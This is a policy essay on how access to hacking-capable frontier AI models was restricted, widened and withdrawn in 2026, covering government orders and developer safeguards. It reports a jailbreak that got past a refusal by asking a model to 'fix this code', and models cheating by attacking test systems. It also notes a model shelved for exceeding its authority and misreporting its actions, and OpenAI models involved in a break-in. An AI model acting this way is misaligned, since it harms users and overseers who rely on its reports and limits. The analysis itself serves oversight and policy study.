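By late 2026, organisations could apply for the newest Mythos model through the verification programmes without waiting for an invitation. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost, so price should exclude fewer organisations.

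### What the executive order offered

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joined could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer could also work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using classified tests of hacking ability.

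The 30-day review period therefore comes before a limited release as well as a general one. The government would see a model like Mythos Preview before any bank or software company did. Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of downloadable models, so a full 30-day review could have taken up to a fifth of that lead.

The order rules out using the framework as a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so an organisation that the government kept off a list of trusted partners couldn't use the order to challenge the decision.

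Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that developers who stay out could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, suggests in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) that developers who engage early may help shape the networks of trusted partners.

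Trump also gave agencies 30 days to help smaller organisations get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". He named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kinds of organisation that Anthropic's 100-million figure tends to exclude. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry to check reported flaws and coordinate patches. The clearinghouse could protect organisations that never get a model, as long as someone has time to write the patches.

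### The order to cut off foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The legal basis was export control, which can apply within the country because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export.

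Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time and had no other practical way to comply with the letter that evening. The letter didn't require it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed available, so Glasswing partners should still have had Mythos Preview.

The department's letter didn't explain its concern, which turned out to come from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

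If those tests are right, cutting off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have had reasons it didn't share. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel, reports that a group of technology and security executives signed a letter asking officials to lift the controls and assess such risks openly in future.

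The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 listed American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but not foreign institutions. Semafor had also reported American concern that some Mythos partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close to China.

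The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic had little bargaining power while the government was blocking its best models.

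After the controls ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on when its other American and foreign partners could get access to Mythos 5, although no published order required it to.

### OpenAI's preview for about 20 partners

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 generally, but on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, it gave the model only to a small group. Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, had asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

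About 20 partners got access through Amazon Bedrock, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI didn't publish their names.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. But *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's wording is probably closer to how the process worked, since OpenAI was unlikely to admit a customer whom officials had rejected.

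OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, below the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own framework. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws but didn't produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users who needed them. It agreed to the process this time because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks.

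The government's part in these releases ranged from an order to an offer:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Voluntary or ordered? | Who chose the users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Glasswing expands | Voluntary | Anthropic, after working with the government and others |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | Voluntary for developers, binding on agencies | Developers and the government together, if a developer takes part |
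| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ordered for foreign nationals, and extended to everyone by Anthropic so that it could comply | The government decided whom to exclude |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns to more than 100 institutions | An exception to the order | The government |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Requested by the government and accepted by OpenAI | OpenAI proposed customers and the government approved them |

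The government's request was harder for OpenAI to refuse because it came two weeks after the order to its competitor Anthropic. RUSI's commentary makes the same point about the executive order, noting that a government can compel a company to provide what it won't offer voluntarily. Fear of a similar order probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

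### The framework since August

CBS News reported on 3 August that the voluntary framework was ready (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials presented it the next day at a White House meeting with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

The government has kept the text of its AI framework secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that other companies, researchers and American allies therefore have to guess what it contains. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that even the companies at the meeting couldn't scan or photograph the document and have had to rely largely on memory. It also reports that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly when an unreleased model causes harm.

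People briefed on the framework say it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. A small developer with a strong closed model may therefore not know whether the government expects to see its model. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies the government hasn't briefed may not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

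The framework exempts open models, though officials told companies that they were considering including them, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). It also does nothing about Chinese developers. The framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that", a source says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government can therefore influence who gets an American model first, but it couldn't use the framework to stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

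It is hard to tell how the framework has worked in practice. The government doesn't appear to have published a list of models it has reviewed or partners it has helped choose. In September, Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, and the White House asked for a delay in British testing. Both decisions fit a policy of putting Americans first, but nobody has shown that either came from the framework.

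On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the White House's AI testing framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others accept that some parts may need to stay confidential but ask for the standards, requirements and operational details. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, but the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

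On 29 September the White House published a separate accord on AI safety practices, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

### Who stays exposed

Early access protects the partners first, and it may make everyone else a more attractive target. If large banks fix their flaws and small banks don't, a criminal who gets a comparable model six months later has good reason to attack the small ones.

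Small organisations benefit when a partner fixes software that they also use, but they get no such help with their own old servers, custom programs and badly chosen settings. A rural hospital may install every Microsoft update and still run a homemade booking system that nobody has checked. Open-source maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them by November. A volunteer maintainer outside Glasswing could face the extra work created by Mythos Preview without access to the model, which many partners were using to write patches.

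Foreign governments can remain exposed even when companies in their countries have access. A partner's fix to a widely used program does not protect a tax office's own software. The organisations that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries, but most countries still had no organisation with access. The June suspension also showed that a government or company abroad could lose access to an American model in one evening because of a dispute it had no part in.

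The RUSI commentary argues that such restrictions push other countries to build their own models or rely on downloadable ones, many of them Chinese. It cites the European Commission's plans for home-grown AI tools and a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that is designing a national model. Projects of this size take much longer to plan than the 18 days the controls lasted, so the controls may have strengthened the case for them but probably didn't cause them. Still, if allies switch to models that nobody can monitor, the United States will have less influence over who uses AI for hacking.

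### What early customers gain

Some of the benefit to approved users is commercial. Suppose one security firm gets a restricted model in April and its rival gets it in September. The first firm has five extra months to train staff, build tools around the model and improve its reputation by finding flaws. After Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms in May, partners could also advertise their access.

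Limiting what partners may do with the model reduces this advantage. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity work, so a bank wasn't supposed to use it to design a better trading system. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its partners to test whether they could do their normal work with GPT-5.6, a general model with large gains in programming and biology. The government's concern was cybersecurity, but the 20 partners also got a better tool for their other work.

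A few weeks of early access are valuable even to an ordinary software company. If 500 engineers worked 5% faster for four weeks, the company would gain 100 weeks of work, or about two years of one engineer's time. That wouldn't ruin a competitor, but if the same companies got every new model early, the gains would accumulate, and customers might start choosing suppliers because they have early access.

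The RUSI commentary suggests that developers can benefit too, because a close relationship with the government over early access could help an AI company win contracts and keep rivals out. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies similarly argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. This argument applies more strongly to small developers of closed models than to open-source developers, who are currently exempt but can't prepare for the rules to be extended to them if they haven't seen them.

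A developer could reduce the distortion of competition by admitting rival firms at the same time and limiting early use to the work that justifies early access. If a general model is safe enough for 20 companies to use for ordinary programming, the developer should also consider whether it could offer everyone a version with the hacking abilities blocked.

### Should companies or governments choose?

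Developers can choose quickly who gets access. Anthropic had about 50 partners searching for flaws within weeks. It also understood the model, hosted it and could close accounts. It could choose organisations in other countries, while the first list Lutnick approved was entirely American.

The developer does business with organisations it is choosing among. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are Glasswing partners, and they also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They would qualify under almost any sensible test because so many people use their software. But if Anthropic turned down a smaller cloud company, that company couldn't find out whether the decision was based on security or on Anthropic's commercial interests.

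If governments chose who gets access, they could correct for this by insisting that a rural hospital gets help even if it would never be a valuable customer. They may also have secret intelligence that an apparently ordinary applicant works for a foreign military, which a developer could not learn from a registration certificate. Voters can also replace a government that chooses badly, if they know how it chooses.

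A government that decides who gets access can also use that power to punish. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, when the Commerce Department cut off access to its models. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the department, but without published criteria Anthropic's customers couldn't rule it out. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the emerging system an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. An American government also answers to American voters, so it has little reason to give a hospital in Kenya an equal chance of access. Other countries have another reason to be suspicious, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones.

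Published criteria with a right of appeal would limit both kinds of abuse. The EU's AI Act is a partial example. The RUSI commentary contrasts it with the American framework, whose threshold is classified, while the Act states publicly when the AI Office may demand access to a model. After the suspension, Anthropic called for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has an interest in such a process, but it would protect the company's competitors and customers equally.

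Criteria could cover the government's reasons for intervening as well as who gets access. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure because other models could do the same things. With such a scale, both sides would have known what they were arguing about even if the government disputed the score.

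Speed is the main difficulty. The RUSI commentary concedes that standards bodies often move too slowly, and proposes agreeing on minimum disclosure and published criteria first and setting formal standards later. Appeals are also slow, and an applicant who won one after three months would have already lost half of a six-month head start.

Slow appeals don't justify keeping everything secret, and Anthropic already publishes the requirements for its verification programmes. But no one independent reviews refusals. A small panel whose members are cleared to see secret evidence could decide appeals within ten working days. The developer would choose users under the published criteria, and the government could object to a particular organisation by giving the panel its reasons. If more organisations qualified than the developer could support, it could reserve some places for small organisations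 and fill these by lottery.

The public also needs to know who gets access. OpenAI named none of its 20 partners, and some of Anthropic's had asked for confidentiality. A developer can respect such requests and still publish how many organisations it admitted and refused, by country, industry and size. These counts would show, for example, that it had admitted 60 large banks and no community banks, without naming any of them.

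## When should access be widened, narrowed or withdrawn?

A developer that limits access to a model should decide at the start under what conditions it will lift the limit. Otherwise it may keep defenders waiting long after attackers have an equally capable model, or widen access because a competitor has launched and then declare the safeguards ready. Approved users also need to know what could lead the developer to withdraw their access.

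Anthropic set a loose condition for widening access when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It hoped to eventually let all its users use models of this class, but it first needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", according to the passage Willison quoted at the time. It planned to try the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. It didn't specify a test score, a number of testing hours or a date.

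### How the public got Fable 5

Nine weeks after that announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. On the same day, it gave approved partners Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified.

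Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's blocks broad. In cybersecurity, it blocks prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, and, as what it calls a safety margin, many requests that are probably harmless. The margin annoys honest users, but it also makes small jailbreaks less useful. For example, someone who gets past the classifier and has Fable 5 list the public services on a server gains almost nothing. In biology, Anthropic blocked nearly everything at first, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

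Anthropic offered several kinds of evidence that the safeguards were ready:

- On hacking tests in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress.
- An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.
- An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards.
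- Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8.

The UK's AI Security Institute got further than the bounty hunters, and was still improving its partial jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

### Did Anthropic meet its condition?

The bug bounty result is good but limited. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, but if they find them at a steady rate, that result is still consistent with about one every 330 hours. A public model attracts far more effort. If 1,000 skilled attackers spent ten hours each, they could find as many as 30 in those 10,000 hours. The true number may be much lower, but 1,000 hours of testing is too little to establish that.

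The 5% figure measures inconvenience and does not measure how many harmful requests got through. It is also an average over all users. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one, the overall rate would still look low, but the model would be useless to security staff.

Whether Anthropic met its condition depends on whether one uses the April or the June version. The April version required progress on blocking the most dangerous outputs, which Anthropic had clearly made. Anthropic also appears to have kept its promise to start with Opus, since it had fitted Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. But in June it described the condition as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". The institute tested for a few days and was still making progress, so its testing couldn't establish that the safeguards were that strong.

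In the same announcement, Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale. This goal is more modest and realistic, but it relies on monitoring as well as blocking, and Anthropic published no detection rate for its monitoring.

The safeguards were also very new. Anthropic had said only a week earlier that it didn't have them yet. It later disclosed that in the month before launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, which may explain how it finished so quickly.

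The decision has held up so far. Days after the launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. By September, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity. These are mostly the company's own findings, though, and a good outcome doesn't show that the evidence in June was sufficient.

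Anthropic could have avoided much of this doubt by publishing a pass mark before the tests. For example, it could have required that two outside teams, each given 20 business days, fail to find a universal jailbreak. Outsiders could then have checked whether the results met that standard, and Anthropic would have found it harder to lower the standard under commercial pressure.

### Widening access one ability at a time

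The limited release continued after Fable 5 came out. The public got the model without its most dangerous abilities, while approved users kept access to those abilities through Mythos 5. Anthropic expected to keep blocking high-risk work on Fable 5 until it had better controls for limiting such work to people it trusts.

Anthropic has since widened public access in small steps. In August it relaxed the biology classifier for everyday medical and school questions. In September it let users of Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though it still sends requests for exploits, penetration testing and finding flaws in compiled programs to its Opus models. Widening access gradually is better than making a single decision to open or close a model, because the developer can gather evidence about each ability separately and reverse one step without undoing the others.

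Anthropic opened up flaw-finding before exploit-writing partly because other public models could already find many of the same flaws. Its draft scale for jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, also gives less weight to capabilities that are already available elsewhere. It uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

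This makes sense for a single developer, but it could weaken safeguards across the industry. If one company relaxes a block because a rival has, the rival can cite that decision when it relaxes the next one. In the April 2025 update to its safety framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Those promises help, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept them.

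### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

OpenAI had to narrow access to a model before any customer had it. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

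OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model. A Critical model, the next level up, needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The company was also still dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run.

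OpenAI also set a rule for alerts from its monitoring of research. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is useful because many developers will be tempted to let work continue until someone proves there is a problem.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In one test, the model had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra refused 91.5% of requests in hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

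With the figure at 91.5%, much still depends on the other safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). An attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI uses in addition to the model's own refusals.

OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. It limited the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and said that defenders in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its trusted access programme, would get them next. By late 2026, however, users with Blue approval alone got GPT-6 Astra with its standard safeguards. OpenAI had either never given Blue users the advanced abilities or had given them and later withdrawn them. A developer that announces the next stage of a release should also announce any change to that plan.

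### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

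Limited release is a poor remedy for these faults. It keeps a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it, but a model can exceed its instructions even when the user is an honest bank. If the model changes a server's settings while fixing a flaw and leaves that out of its report, the bank's staff may not know what to check. A small trial on isolated systems, with participants acting as testers rather than customers, could still help the developer study the problem.

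In November, OpenAI described checks to catch such problems at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to outsiders. During research, OpenAI mainly contains the model in isolated environments. For staff use, it tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. For release, it adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people. OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before major training runs continue, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes fully rigorous arguments as a goal the company is still working towards.

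Giving a model to 20 approved partners is already a release to outsiders, so a developer should hold a further review before releasing it to everyone. The reviewers also need some independence. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it will sometimes give up a launch, but nobody outside the company has to agree that a model is ready.

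### Practical triggers

These cases suggest conditions that a developer could publish before a limited release begins.

| Evidence | Widen access | Narrow access | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of safeguards | Outside teams with enough time find no universal jailbreak | A jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability | People are using a universal jailbreak that the developer can't block |
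| Incidents | Monitoring catches staged attacks quickly | One customer misuses the model or loses a login | Misuse is spreading and the developer can't identify the accounts |
| The model's behaviour | It stays within its instructions in realistic tests | It exceeds them only when it has certain tools | It exceeds them and conceals what it did |
| Patch progress | Maintainers are keeping up with reports | Unread reports are piling up | Not a reason alone |
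| Rival models | Anyone can download a model with the same ability | Not a reason alone | Not a reason alone |

The response should be no wider than the problem. If a thief steals one bank's login, the developer should suspend that login and perhaps the bank's account. If a jailbreak unlocks one ability, the developer should block that ability. The technique that led the government to suspend Fable 5 in June was very narrow. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, explained that the researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, which it refused to do, and then asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the results by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches. Willison (2026) agreed with her that treating this as a dangerous jailbreak was absurd, since fixing bugs is what coding models are for. A new classifier soon blocked the technique, and Anthropic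 could have added it without anyone losing access to the model.

Severity scores would speed up decisions about access if the developer chose an action for each level in advance. A developer using Anthropic's scale, for example, could promise to fix a level 1 jailbreak in the next routine update and a level 3 jailbreak within two days. At level 4, it could withdraw the affected ability at once, and the whole model if that didn't work.

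Progress on patching should affect who gets access next more than whether access widens at all. Open-source maintainers are so far behind on patches that a developer that waited for them to finish might never widen access. When reports of flaws pile up, the developer should slow its own scanning and admit people who write patches before more people who look for flaws.

A rival model that anyone can download is the strongest reason to widen access. A rival's closed model is a weaker reason, because its developer can still block misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro now offers anyone hacking ability similar to that of Mythos 5, so keeping Mythos 5 from defenders protects much less than it did in June. The restriction still gives some protection, because criminals would find a hosted model easier to use than Kimi, which needs expensive hardware. The case for restricting Mythos 5.2 is stronger, because it scored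 76.3% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

A restriction on access should also have an expiry date. If the developer had to renew the restriction every three months and publish its reasons, it couldn't leave the restriction in place just because nobody had reviewed it.

### What withdrawal costs defenders

Withdrawing a model immediately deprives defenders of it but doesn't affect attackers who use other models. Suppose a hospital group's security team checks 200 possible flaws a week with a restricted model and 40 without it. If the team lost access for 18 days, as long as the government's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted, it would fall about 410 checks behind. Some of the unchecked flaws may be real, and the team may have been halfway through fixing other flaws when it lost access.

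The damage can spread to organisations that never had an account. Security companies are building Mythos 5 into products for hospitals and utilities, so an outage could disable a tool whose users don't know which model it runs on. Automated work is also vulnerable to interruptions. When OpenAI's monitoring interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review it and continue, but a task running through the API stops. For example, a defender who started a scan of 500 servers on Friday evening may find on Monday that it stopped after 60.

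Withdrawing a model is much easier when nobody outside the developer depends on it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. No customer had to change anything. Developers therefore have good reason to find serious faults before approved users build their work around a model.

Delaying a model does less harm than withdrawing it, especially if defenders get another model in the meantime. Days after announcing a delay to Astra, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less capable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

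### What notice and fallback are users owed?

The notice a developer owes users depends on why access is ending. When a developer retires a model or tightens its admission rules for ordinary reasons, 90 days would be fair. That is the usual period for fixing a reported flaw, so users could finish the repairs they had begun. Anthropic gave subscribers two weeks' notice that Fable 5 would leave their plans on 23 June, after which they would need to buy credits to use it. Two weeks is enough for a billing change, but too little for a hospital that has to replace a security tool.

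In an emergency, advance notice could help an attacker, so the developer should be able to stop access at once. Within the hour, it should tell honest users what has stopped, which models still work and when they will hear more. If it suspends a single customer, it should also give a reason as soon as that is safe and name a person who can review the decision. OpenAI's special terms for approved users let the company suspend access without a refund. Returning the unused money would be fairer, unless the customer had broken the rules.

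When a developer withdraws access to a model, the fallback must be able to do the user's work. A penetration tester who loses access to Mythos 5 gains little from an older model that refuses to discuss exploits. The developer should approve each user in advance for an older model with relaxed safeguards, and test that customers' software can switch to it. If the developer suspects that the customer is the attacker, it should also restore the older model's usual safeguards. Users also need a way to export their findings, because losing track of a list of unpatched flaws is dangerous.

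Users should always be able to tell when a developer has limited a model. Fable 5 notifies users of its fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology, but at launch Anthropic also planned to weaken some of its help with AI development without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and its statement that the methods might include altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic wanted to hinder people building competing models, who could look for a way around a block if they could see it. The same approach would be dangerous in security work, because if a secretly weakened model found no flaws in a hospital's code, the staff might conclude that the code was safe.
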